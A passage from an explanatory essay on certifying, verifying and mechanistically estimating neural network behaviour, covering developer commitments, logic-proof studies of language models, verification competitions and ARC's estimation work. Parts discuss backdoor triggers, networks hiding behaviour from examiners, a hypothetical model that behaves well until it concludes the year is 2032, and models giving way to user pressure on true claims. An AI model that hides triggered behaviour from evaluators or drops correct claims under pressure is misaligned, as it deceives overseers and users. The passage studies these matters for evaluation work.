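The following example applies these philosophers' ideas to certificates for neural networks, which the works discussed so far do not address. Suppose a developer publishes the version of f whose last weight is 3 instead of 1, and certifies that these are the weights. The developer has tested it only on inputs with the larger number first, and so has never seen an output above 1. The developer is still committed to f(0, 1) = 3, because this follows from the certified file.

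If the developer has also advertised that f never exceeds 1 on inputs between 0 and 1, it has made two claims that can't both be true. An evaluator can run the network on (0, 1) and challenge the developer with the result. The developer can't defend itself by saying that it never claimed f could reach 3. It may withdraw the bound, or it may discover that it published the wrong file and withdraw the certificate. As with Beth and the butler, logic doesn't determine which claim must be withdrawn.

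The developer of a language model is in the same position on a much larger scale. By certifying the file, it commits itself to every exactly stated fact about what the ideal network computes, including faults that nobody has found. The weights may not settle whether a particular answer counts as a fault. If somebody finds a fault years later, the developer can't dismiss it by saying that nobody knew about it at the time. As in Frege's case, the discovery doesn't show that the developer was careless. Continuing to offer the model while ignoring the fault would be much harder to excuse.

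Being committed to the consequences of a model's weights does not give anyone grounds to believe that the model has no faults. Suppose two developers each certify a model without checking it for hidden triggers, and only one of the models has one. Each developer is committed to the truth about its own model, whatever that is, but nobody could tell from the certificates which model has the trigger. A developer needs a derivation or some other evidence to be entitled to say that a model has no trigger.

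One of Skovgaard-Olsen's own principles, included mainly for completeness, seems to make entitlement easier to get than this, but it is too generous for this purpose. Under the principle, a speaker who is entitled to some claims is also entitled to whatever those claims entail. The developer whose model has no trigger would then be entitled to say so without having checked, provided that it was entitled to its statement of the weights. But an evaluator can ask the developer to show that the absence of a trigger follows from the weights, and a developer that has not done the work cannot show this.

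Being answerable for a claim plausibly provides some evidence for it, because a developer that will be penalised for any faults has a reason to look for them before it certifies anything. How good the evidence is depends on the size of the penalty, the chance that somebody will discover the fault, whether the developer has a method that could have found it, and whether outsiders can raise challenges. If the weights are private, outsiders can challenge the developer only with outputs they have seen, and the results on group reasoning suggest that it is a mistake to leave the search for awkward consequences to the party that made the claim.

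### Whether models accept the consequences of what they say

Language models also produce sentences that look like assertions, so we can ask whether a model believes these sentences, or is at least committed to what follows from them. A model has not asserted its weights, so any commitments it has must come from its outputs. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) use a deliberately undemanding notion of belief, based on whether a model endorses a claim, gives reasons for it and draws inferences from it.

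Brandom's approach can assume even less about the model, since a listener can work out what follows from a chatbot's statement without deciding whether the chatbot has any beliefs. But a commitment in his sense is an obligation to defend a claim, and it isn't clear that a model can have obligations. Philosophers disagree about whether a model can assert anything. If it can't, the company that offers it may be the only party anyone can hold to the model's statements.

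Researchers can measure whether a model's statements in one context fit what it says in another. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) say that an assertion creates "epistemic obligations", which are further claims that the speaker cannot coherently deny. They asked nine leading models of the time to write proofs for 300 problems in propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if"). For each step, the models had to cite the earlier claims it followed from, five at most, and a program checked whether the step did follow from them.

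Many of the proofs contained elementary mistakes. GPT-5.2, for example, inferred A15 from "A16 or A15". Arkoudas and Batzoglou took one faulty step from every proof with a logical error of this kind and asked the model that had written it whether the conclusion followed. All nine models rejected every faulty step they were shown and gave correct counterexamples. On average, each model rated the difficulty of spotting its errors below 2 on a scale from 1 (trivial) to 5.

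The number of proofs affected ranged from 58 of 300 for GPT-5.2 (19%) to 161 of 300 for Gemini 2.5 Pro (54%). Arkoudas and Batzoglou also state that a random GPT-5.2 proof has a nearly 40% chance of conflicting with the model's own judgements, but that figure comes from an index whose logarithmic formula magnifies small shares. The plain proportion is 19%. Stronger models have since replaced all nine models, so the percentages may well be out of date.

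Frege couldn't see the contradiction until Russell derived it for him, whereas the models could recognise each bad step when they saw it on its own. In Levi's terms, their errors are failures of performance, more like distraction than a lack of calculating capacity. Arkoudas and Batzoglou acknowledge that a model that can recognise its own mistakes can help to correct them. However, the experiment did not test everything Skovgaard-Olsen asks of a speaker. The models judged isolated steps, and nobody challenged them to defend or withdraw the proofs those steps came from.

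The weights determine one output for the request to write a proof and another for the question about a single step. This involves no contradiction, because a function can give different outputs for different inputs. The outputs conflict only if we read both as claims by the same speaker.

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, studied whether models grasp what an assertion requires of the speaker. They used a puzzle from the philosopher G. E. Moore. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could well be true, but it is absurd to assert, because a speaker who asserts that it is raining represents herself as believing it. The team built such sentences from 200 statements and asked 12 models whether a speaker called Robin made sense when she said them sincerely. Overall, the models accepted these sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than plain contradictions,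 as people do. When Robin was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points with the models' reasoning mode on and 40 with it off.

The models did less well when Zheng and colleagues compared their answers in the roles of speaker and listener. In one situation, Robin's evidence showed that something was true, but she believed it was false. When the models chose what Robin could say, they allowed only the statement that it was false. But when they were given Moore's kind of sentence and asked who could have said it, they included this same Robin. Several models mentioned Moore by name in their reasoning in more than 89% of cases. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers. All the questions were about an invented person, so the results are only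 indirect evidence about how models treat their own assertions.

A speaker who accepts good challenges should also resist bad ones. Sokol and colleagues put eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026 under conversational pressure over basic claims such as 2 + 2 = 4, without offering any specific evidence against the claims. Some models that had correctly rejected the claim that Barcelona is the capital of Spain accepted it after the user argued that friends should trust each other. Some of the newer models held out longer but could still give way. The researchers searched for lines of conversation that would make a model give way, so their results don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

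An evaluator can't reliably predict a model's behaviour by working out what its statements commit it to. If a model generates the sentence "I would never delete a user's files without permission", the evaluator can infer that it ought to refuse a command to delete files without permission. Whether it will refuse depends on its output for that command, which is a different input, and the earlier statement is only limited evidence of what that output will be.

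## Proving what a network will do on every input

Verification aims to prove from a network's weights that it has a stated property on every input in a stated set. Fink, Adiego and colleagues state the general task in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*: given a set X of allowed inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, show that f(x) is in Y whenever x is in X. Engineers have to translate a rule such as "the temperature must never go above 60°C" into this form before software can check it. For the six-weight network f, X contains all pairs of numbers between 0 and 1, and Y contains all numbers up to 1.

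### Ranges, straight lines and cases

The method that needs the least computation replaces every number in the forward pass with a range. If x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1, then x1 - x2 lies between -1 and 1, and ReLU turns this into a range from 0 to 1. The other neuron has the same range, so the sum lies between 0 and 2. The hurried evaluator who thought that f can reach 2 may have misread this calculation, which shows only that f can't exceed 2. The method ignores the connection between the neurons, which can't both output 1 on the same input. The first outputs 1 only when x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, and the second only when x1 = 0 and x2 = 1.

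Such losses can grow from layer to layer. In *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, Urban analyses a toy network for runway warnings, with six inputs between -1 and 1, four layers of three neurons, and two outputs. The highest value in any neuron's range is about 6 in the first layer, 27 in the second, 162 in the third and 1,054 in the fourth. The property requires the first output to be larger than the second, but the computed difference between them ranges from -6,171 to 5,000. Because that range includes negative values, the software raises an alarm, although the network may well have the property. Urban compares the method to rounding up every price on a shopping list, so that a total of €14.20 becomes €16. The estimate is never too low, but it can wrongly suggest that the shopper has too little money.

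Splitting the inputs into two cases, by which number is larger, gives the true bound of 1, because in each case one neuron outputs 0 and the other outputs at most 1.

Bound propagation, in its more precise forms, can get the same result without splitting, by carrying formulas through the network instead of bare ranges. When z lies between -1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the straight line (z + 1)/2, which joins its values at the two ends. Applying this to both neurons gives

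f(x1, x2) ≤ (x1 - x2 + 1)/2 + (x2 - x1 + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel because the formulas, unlike the ranges, record that both neurons depend on the same two numbers.

Straight lines are not always enough. Take the three-neuron network g that updates Rule 110, let its inputs l, c and r be any numbers between 0 and 1, and try to show that g never falls below 0. The first neuron's input is c + r, which is never negative, so ReLU leaves it unchanged. Straight lines for the other two neurons give

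g(l, c, r) ≥ (c + r) - (c + r)/2 - (l + c + r)/3 = (c + r)/6 - l/3,

which can be as low as -1/3, so the property remains unproved. Now split on whether c + r is greater than 1. If it isn't, the second and third neurons output 0, and g = c + r, which is not negative. If it is, the first two neurons together contribute exactly 1 and the third subtracts at most 1, so g is again at least 0.

Branch-and-bound automates this combination. The software computes bounds for the whole input set and stops if they prove the property. Otherwise it splits the problem into cases by the sign of a neuron's input, or divides the input set, and repeats the process for each part. Most tools also search for an input that breaks the property. A run ends with a proof, a counterexample or no answer within the time limit, much like the "yes", "no" and "?" of algorithmic knowledge.

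Every neuron whose input may be positive or negative can require another split, and each split can double the number of cases. With 300 such neurons there are up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Software usually has to check far fewer, because many combinations can't occur (f's two neurons are never both active) and a good bound can settle a group of cases at once. According to Fink and colleagues, tools that combine these methods have verified properties of networks with tens of thousands of ReLU neurons, but splitting can still make the running time grow exponentially.

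### Why no known method is fast for every network

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly (in polynomial time) check the evidence for a "yes". An NP-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. In verification, the problem is whether some input breaks a given property. The evidence can be a list of which neurons are active, because a computer can quickly work out whether any input that activates exactly those neurons breaks the property.

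The proof turns a famous NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT puzzle has variables that can be true or false, and clauses such as "a or b or not c". The question is whether some choice of values makes every clause true. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, gives a version of the translation that is short enough to follow in full:

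1. Each variable becomes an input z, with 1 for true and 0 for false.
2. For the literal "a", two neurons compute 2 ReLU(z - ½) - 2 ReLU(z - 1). This is 1 when z = 1, and 0 when z is at most ½. Two further neurons do the reverse for "not a".
3. For each clause, the network adds up its three literals to get a sum s. Two neurons then compute ReLU(s) - ReLU(s - 1), which is s with a cap of 1.
4. The output neuron adds up the results for all the clauses.

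If every input is 0 or 1, the output is the number of true clauses. Inputs between 0 and 1 never give a higher output than the zeros and ones they round to. A 3-SAT puzzle with m clauses therefore has a solution exactly when the network's output can reach m. The network needs only 4n + 2m + 1 neurons for a puzzle with n variables, so a fast verifier for all ReLU networks could also be used to solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

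Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. This is the conjecture that P, the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, is smaller than NP. Showing that a problem is NP-complete doesn't prove the conjecture, and in September 2026 Wurm still stated consequences of this kind conditionally.

Wurm also shows that some questions about a network are harder to answer than others. Checking whether an output only ever rises as one input rises is as hard as ordinary verification. Detecting a backdoor, a trigger that makes a network misbehave, is probably harder. The evaluator has to determine whether some trigger works on every input in a given set, and checking each candidate trigger is itself a verification problem. When each part of the trigger comes from a finite list of values, the problem is complete for the next level of the polynomial hierarchy. In that case,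 no manageable number of ordinary robustness checks can replace the search unless the hierarchy collapses.

Verification also becomes harder when the weights are uncertain, as when radiation flips bits in memory or an analog chip stores numbers imprecisely. If two neurons in a row pass numbers on unchanged, the output is w₂ × w₁ × x. When the weights are known, this is a straight line, and verification is easy. When both weights may vary, the output contains a product of two unknowns, and enough such products can express any system of polynomial equations. Wurm proves that verification is then as hard as deciding whether such a system has a solution in real numbers, even if each weight may vary only within a very narrow range. Evaluators therefore have good reason to establish the exact weights before trying to prove anything about them.

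These theorems concern the hardest networks of each kind, as does the exponential worst case that Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange found for some transformers. None of these results shows that a particular trained network is hard to verify. Image classifiers, for example, aren't trained to encode 3-SAT puzzles. Software also solves many large 3-SAT puzzles in practice, and the search method in one network verifier, NeuralSAT, comes from such software. Developers can also choose training methods that make their networks easier to verify.

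But verification can remain hard even after every weight in a network has been changed slightly at random. Wurm reports a result by Soltanalian that no verifier that always answers correctly has a polynomial expected running time on such networks, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm. Evaluators who suspect deliberate concealment face a further limit, because under standard cryptographic assumptions some networks hide behaviour that no efficient examiner can find.

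### What verifiers can prove now

The best evidence on ordinary networks comes from an annual competition between verification tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the July 2026 results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each task consists of a network, an exact property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150.

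The main track had 3,373 tasks on 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses bound propagation and branch-and-bound on graphics chips. It settled 3,164 tasks (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108, and its developers had created it in two months with the programming agent Claude Code. The overall percentage is somewhat flattering, since almost a third of the tasks concern a single sentence classifier with about 4,000 weights. Results for α,β-CROWN on some of the benchmarks vary widely:

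| Networks | Weights in each | Tasks | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
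| Tiny ImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard its properties are to prove. The tool proved all 18 properties of a network with 138 million weights, but only 61.5% of the properties of transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Difficulty depends more on how many neurons remain undecided over the input set, and on how well simple formulas can approximate the network's other operations, such as the softmax in a transformer.

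Many of the properties are also narrow. The most common kind is local robustness, which means that small changes to one particular picture don't alter the network's answer. One group of tasks allows each colour value in a small photograph to change by at most 1/255. A proof covers an enormous number of altered pictures, but they all look almost identical to the original, and each new photograph needs its own proof. Broader claims can be false. In a separate track, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to all 50 claims in a benchmark about whether the aircraft networks are monotonic, meaning that an output moves in only one direction as an input rises.

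The results of SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, give a rough idea of how much splitting contributes. SuperSimple searches for counterexamples, then tries bound propagation without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples to the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs to the winner's 1,982. Part of the gap in proofs comes from its more basic approach to everything else, including running without a graphics chip.

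The revised premise 3 requires both a method and a good reason to trust its result. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, except in borderline cases where rounding matters. But the competition doesn't yet require tools to produce proofs that other software can check, so if a tool wrongly reports a property as proved, the organisers will usually notice only if another tool finds a counterexample. One entry, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer tasks, compared with 123 for the winner. No other tool refuted any of ACT's results on these tasks, so ACT may well be right. However, ten of its answers to other tasks were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a longer-term goal, but an evaluator with a lot at stake would have reason to insist on them now.

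Much broader proofs are possible for some small networks. Bhattacharjee and colleagues certified 12 of the 15 networks that a language model had written for them, each on every input in a stated domain. Each network took about a minute of computing or less. One network checks 16-digit card numbers with the Luhn formula, which adds up a contribution of 0 to 9 from each digit. The total has only 145 possible values, so a proof that works through them covers all 10¹⁶ numbers in a tenth of a second. Another network checks completed Sudoku grids. It repeats one simple pattern of weights for every row, column and box, so checking the pattern proves that the network is right for all 9⁸¹ ways of filling the grid.

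One of the 12 certified networks, which gives the day of the week for any date from 1600 to 2399, had to be corrected first. Tests showed that it was off by one day for every date because the language model had used the wrong constant. The team corrected the constant and certified the network in eight seconds by trying every date. In a further test with 30 new specifications, they certified 25 networks as exact on the first attempt. These results show that a huge number of possible inputs does not by itself prevent certification. But the networks had two advantages that ordinary training does not provide. They compute rules that somebody could state exactly, and the language model had arranged their weights in a regular way.

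### The largest language-model results

Verification of language models is much less advanced. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that work on transformers has concentrated on robustness to small changes rather than on guarantees about rare events, which are often what a safety evaluator cares about.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) may be the most ambitious attempt so far. It examines whether the prediction of GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million weights, stays the same when all the numbers that represent a prompt's tokens change slightly. These changes are typically 0.001 to 0.002, only 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the region around a prompt contains no other prompt. A certificate therefore shows that the prediction is stable under these small numerical changes, but not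 what the model would do if a user changed one word.

The certificates for the whole model are also not strict proofs, because the method approximates the network by a simpler formula and estimates part of the resulting error from samples, then doubles the estimate for safety. The team looked for counterexamples in 450 combinations of input and size of change, including some on a smaller model, and found none. That is encouraging, but verification is supposed to make such tests unnecessary. On a version of GPT-2 with 355 million weights, the method certified 41.1% of cases, while a search failed to find counterexamples in 90.9%. Each sample took about 45 minutes.

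Their results for the first layer need no such estimate. They also show that a proof can distinguish two mechanisms that had received the same label. Earlier researchers had identified two of GPT-2's attention heads (separate units of the attention mechanism) as detectors of repeated words. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 sentences with a repeated name. They proved that one head keeps the same main target under changes of up to 0.0005 in all 60 sentences, but could prove this for the other head in only one sentence.

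### How understanding can shorten a proof

The proof that f never exceeds 1 is short because we understand what f does. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding a trained network also allows shorter proofs about it. They trained 151 small transformers, from different random starting weights, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had one layer, one attention head and 8,320 weights. On average, the transformers were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

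The team wanted to prove a minimum for this accuracy, so unlike the properties above, the claim allows some wrong answers. Each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain calculation never overstates the accuracy of any network with this architecture. The second is the record of doing that calculation with the weights of one particular network. The number of arithmetic operations therefore serves as a measure of the proof's length. The team tried 102 strategies, including these:

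| Strategy | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also treat all much smaller numbers together | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for shared terms | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 34.9% |

Running the network on every input requires no understanding of how it works. The next strategy uses the architecture, in which the attention head mixes contributions from the four numbers in varying proportions. For example, the network is right on the input 5, 12, 60, 20 if it is right on all the related inputs that keep the largest number and the last number and use only one of the others, such as 5, 5, 60, 20 and 12, 12, 60, 20. Checking only these simpler inputs reduces the work by a factor of about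 four million.

To shorten the proofs, the team had to understand what the network had learned. They found from the weights that the attention a number receives grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by 1, and hardly depends on the last number in the input. The head then copies the numbers it attends to into the output, so numbers well below the maximum have little influence. A proof can treat these numbers as a group and assume they have the worst possible effect, instead of checking each one.

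The correction in the table deals with the same loss that gave f a bound of 2. When two terms in a sum both depend on a number y, bounding them separately allows y to have a different value in each. If the second term depends mainly on y, moving its average for each y into the first term puts most of the effect of y in one term. This step raised the proved accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of work.

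Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs generally needed more understanding and gave weaker bounds. Among the short proofs, the bounds tended to be better for networks that more closely matched the simple description of attention. Even in this tiny example, shortening the proof weakens the bound considerably. A bound of 95.3% allows about 790,000 wrong answers, while the networks gave about 13,000 on average. A bound of 70.2% would be useless for most safety purposes.

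The main obstacle was what the team calls structureless noise. The calculation that determines attention multiplies several tables of weights together. Each table is a simple pattern plus a small remainder with no visible order. When the network runs, these remainders have little combined effect. But a proof that doesn't multiply out the tables in full has to assume that the remainders combine in the worst possible way. This made the error bound orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the bound on accuracy became trivial. The team suspects that there is often no short explanation of why such noise doesn't build up, in which case better understanding would not remove the problem.

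Later work has used the method partly to evaluate explanations of networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes an explanation as good if it allows a bound that is tight and takes little computation. In 2025, Wu and others applied this to networks that had learned group operations (a generalisation of addition), and a more detailed explanation gave them tighter bounds without making the proof longer.

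People still had to write each proof by hand, which *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) identifies as the main barrier to larger models. It gives a general method for producing proofs from a crosscoder, a separately trained tool that describes a network's internal values at many layers as combinations of items from one shared list. The method bounds the difference between the network and this description one layer at a time, multiplying the earlier error by the most that the layer can amplify a difference and then adding the layer's new error. If every layer could double a difference, an initial error of 0.01 could grow to more than 10 after ten layers.

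The team tried this on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes simple stories. They got informative bounds for individual layers of neurons, but the bound for the whole model was too loose to guarantee anything. Gross and colleagues had already suggested getting around such accumulated errors by reasoning about the typical effect of the noise instead of assuming the worst.

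## Estimating behaviour from the weights without running the network

An evaluator who doesn't need a proof can estimate a network's average behaviour instead of assuming the worst case. The usual method is sampling, which means running the network on randomly drawn inputs and averaging the results. To make a mechanistic estimate, the evaluator instead deduces the average from the structure of the weights.

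The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and colleagues work, has made such estimates its main project. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) uses an example to explain how they differ from sampling. Suppose a rough analysis of a network that reads n bits suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs. Sampling gives an estimate of about 1. A mechanistic estimate keeps the average of 0 for all the other inputs, because nothing in the analysis connects them with those 100. The result is 100/2ⁿ, which is almost 0 for large n. Mechanistic methods are therefore allowed to run the network, but not to generalise from the runs. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic" beyond this.

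### The average of the six-weight network

An average depends on which inputs are likely, so the evaluator has to choose a distribution. Let x1 and x2 be independent standard normal numbers, which follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. (The variance is the average squared distance from the mean.) Inputs can now lie outside the range from 0 to 1, so the bound of 1 on f no longer applies. The mean of f takes three steps:

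1. The difference x1 - x2 is also normal, with mean 0 and variance 1 + 1 = 2. The same is true of x2 - x1.
2. If a normal number has mean 0 and variance σ², its mean after ReLU is σ/√(2π). With σ = √2, this is 1/√π, or about 0.564.
3. The output adds the two neurons, so its mean is 2/√π, or about 1.128.

Sampling would need about 7,300 runs to get a typical error of 0.01, and 100 times as many for each further decimal place.

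The mean of a sum is the sum of the means even when the terms are related, but variances add this way only when the terms are uncorrelated. Each neuron's output has a variance of 1 - 1/π, or about 0.682, so treating the two neurons as independent gives f a variance of 1.363. Their covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, is negative because the neurons are never active together. It equals -1/π, or about -0.318, and adding it twice brings the variance of f down to its true value of 0.727.

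This mistake doesn't affect the mean of f, but it would affect the next layer. Add a neuron that computes ReLU(f - 2). Its mean depends on how often f exceeds 2 and by how much:

| What the calculation carries forward about f | Mean of ReLU(f - 2) |
|---|---|
| Mean, and variance with the neurons treated as independent | 0.154 |
| Mean and correct variance | 0.068 |
| Mean, correct variance and third cumulant | 0.102 |
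| Everything (the exact answer) | 0.101 |

Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. The first is the mean, the second is the variance (or the covariance, for two different quantities), and the third measures lopsidedness. For a normal distribution, all cumulants from the third onwards are zero. The estimates in the first two rows of the table treat f as normal, although it is never negative and has a long tail on one side. Including the third cumulant corrects most of the resulting error.

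### Cumulant propagation

Wu and colleagues estimate a network's average outputs from its actual weights, without running it, for networks with hundreds of neurons per layer. The inputs are standard normal. Each weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, where n is the width, or number of neurons per layer. This is a common starting point for training. The team judges the method by its average error over many such networks.

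The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose K, the highest order of cumulant to track.
2. Write down the cumulants of the inputs. Each input has variance 1, and all the other cumulants are 0.
3. At each table of weights, work out the cumulants of the weighted sums from those of their terms. For example, the variance of 3a + 2b is 9 times the variance of a, plus 4 times the variance of b, plus 12 times their covariance. This step adds no error of its own.
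4. At each activation function, replace the function with a series of polynomials, called a Hermite expansion. A general formula then converts the cumulants before the function into those after it. The formula has infinitely many terms, so keep only the first few.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 up to the output, and report its first cumulant.

The approximation is in step 4. In the formula for the covariance of two neurons' outputs, the first term contains the covariance of their inputs, the second its square, the third its cube, and so on. For two different neurons in a wide random network, the input covariance is on the order of 1/√n, or about 0.06 at width 256, so the later terms are negligible. The later terms matter much more in the six-weight network, because the inputs to its two neurons have a covariance of -2. The first term alone gives an output covariance of -0.5 and the first two together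 give -0.341, compared with the true value of -0.318.

Terms that relate a neuron to itself are harder to handle, because a neuron's variance doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. Cutting the series short for these terms would leave an error that remains at any width. The method therefore uses separate expansions for the powers of each neuron's output, and when K is odd it also tracks one summary number from the next order up. Without these two adjustments, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider.

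### Less arithmetic than sampling

Sampling takes about 1/ε² runs to reach a typical error of ε. Each run takes on the order of n² multiplications, so the total is n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that the basic form of cumulant propagation needs no more than this, apart from a constant factor. They also prove that a version that stores the higher cumulants more compactly needs only n/ε² multiplications, a factor of n fewer than sampling.

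Both theorems hold the number of layers fixed while the width grows. They also assume polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, though the team expects the proofs can be extended. The second theorem applies only when ε is at most on the order of 1/n. At width 256, sampling would take roughly 65,000 runs to reach that accuracy. Both theorems bound the average error over random weights, so they don't guarantee accuracy for the particular network an evaluator has.

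The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* tested the method on ReLU networks. For networks of width 256 with 4 hidden layers, the best versions beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases reaching the same squared error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. With 2 hidden layers the advantage was about a thousandfold, but with 8 the fourth-order version did worse than sampling. The paper conjectures that the squared error grows at most in proportion to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, n is the width and K is the order of the version, which would mean that extra depth hurts higher-order versions most. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, not running time. The paper acknowledges that the method often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has seriously optimised the code.

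### Rare events

Low-probability estimation means estimating the probability of an event too rare to appear in a feasible number of runs. Sampling is nearly useless for this because, if the probability is well below 1/N, N runs will usually contain no example, and guessing zero would be more accurate on average. Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with one that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that its mean output is the probability that the input exceeds 3. Using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 runs, their method had a relative error of under 30% for probabilities around 1 in 570,000. It outperformed every alternative they tried until the probabilities were nearly 100 times smaller than that.

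*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the safety example of a hypothetical model that checks every input for signs of the date and behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Evaluators could test it on newspaper articles with altered dates, but a capable model might spot the inconsistencies. By studying the model's internals, analysts might find three neurons that each check for a different clue, and learn that the behaviour changes when all three are active. They wouldn't need to know how to write an input that activates them all.

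*Competing with sampling* gives a similar example with numbers. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. About three million runs are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately, but seeing all three conditions together would take about 10¹⁸ runs. The estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ is correct only if the conditions are independent. If they always occur together, the probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher. The two neurons of f look like separate units in the list of weights, but assuming that they were independent nearly doubled the variance. In experiments, researchers can check an estimate by running the network many times, and Wu and colleagues used 17 billion runs per network to establish the true averages. A probability of 10⁻¹⁸ is too small to check this way, so an evaluator would have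 to rely on the derivation.

The results for trained language models are less encouraging. Hilton describes experiments on transformers with one to four layers, where the rare event was that a chosen token, such as "tree", got the highest score. The probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion, and each method could use about 100,000 runs. The best method based on internals made limited use of them. It split the network's final internal state for each sampled input into two parts and paired every first part with every second part, which turned n samples into n² artificial ones. This worked better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, which draws inputs that make the event more likely and then corrects for having done so.

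### A contest on deeper networks

In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the platform AIcrowd opened a public contest to estimate the average outputs of random networks. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, and any amount of help from language models. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says that ARC's own methods break down as networks get deeper, and that ARC strongly expects the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

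Phase 1 of the contest did not support this. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) increased the depth from the warm-up's 8 layers to 32 and kept the width at 256. After the phase ended, AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reported that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling.

*A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a survey of the contestants' public write-ups, reports that methods tracking means and variances reached an error that no extra computation could reduce. One contestant found that an error in a layer's means passes through the next layer almost unchanged, so the errors of all 32 layers accumulate. Higher-order methods did not help much. The gain from ARC's third-order method fell from 46-fold at 4 layers to 1.3-fold at 32, and the fourth-order method ran out of memory on a machine with 122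 gigabytes.

*Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes one of the strongest published entries. It runs every network on the same fixed set of input directions, which are spread evenly by a mathematical construction and chosen without using the weights. AIcrowd scores an entry by multiplying its squared error by the share of the computing budget it uses (counted as at least half), and this entry's score was 4.2 times better than that of the reference method, ordinary Monte Carlo sampling. Other contestants combined sampling with calculation. One used calculated averages from the middle of the network to correct a sample's chance errors, which cut the squared error by a factor of about 2.4.

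The survey has a large gap because the leading entrants published nothing. Their squared errors were roughly a hundred times smaller than the best in any write-up, and close to the noise in the values the contest used as the truth. Contest entries can't show what the best possible algorithm would be, but they do show that cumulant propagation was not the leading method for networks this deep in an open contest with prize money.

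For Phase 2, AIcrowd changed the networks' width to 1,024 neurons and their depth to 16 layers to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026. A contestant's post gives 15 November as the date for announcing the winners.

### Trained networks with 10, 32 and 432 weights

ARC compares its results on random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would update the estimation method each time training adjusts the weights. Cumulant propagation starts by treating each layer's values as normally distributed and adds the lowest-order corrections. Training can make a single higher-order correction matter more than all the lower ones, and a method that stops at the third or fourth order will miss it. In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress on one trained case, a network with a single, very wide hidden layer in which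 training sets only the output weights.

*AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), presents a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, meant as test cases for attempts to understand networks completely. ARC has spent the most time on a family of networks that read a sequence of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest.

One of these networks handles two numbers, x0 and x1, so that the second largest is simply the smaller. It has two neurons and 10 weights and is wrong about once in 13,000 inputs. ARC derives that figure as follows:

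1. The answer depends on which of two output scores is higher. The difference between the scores has the form a₀x₀ - a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and change only when the input crosses one of a few lines through the origin.
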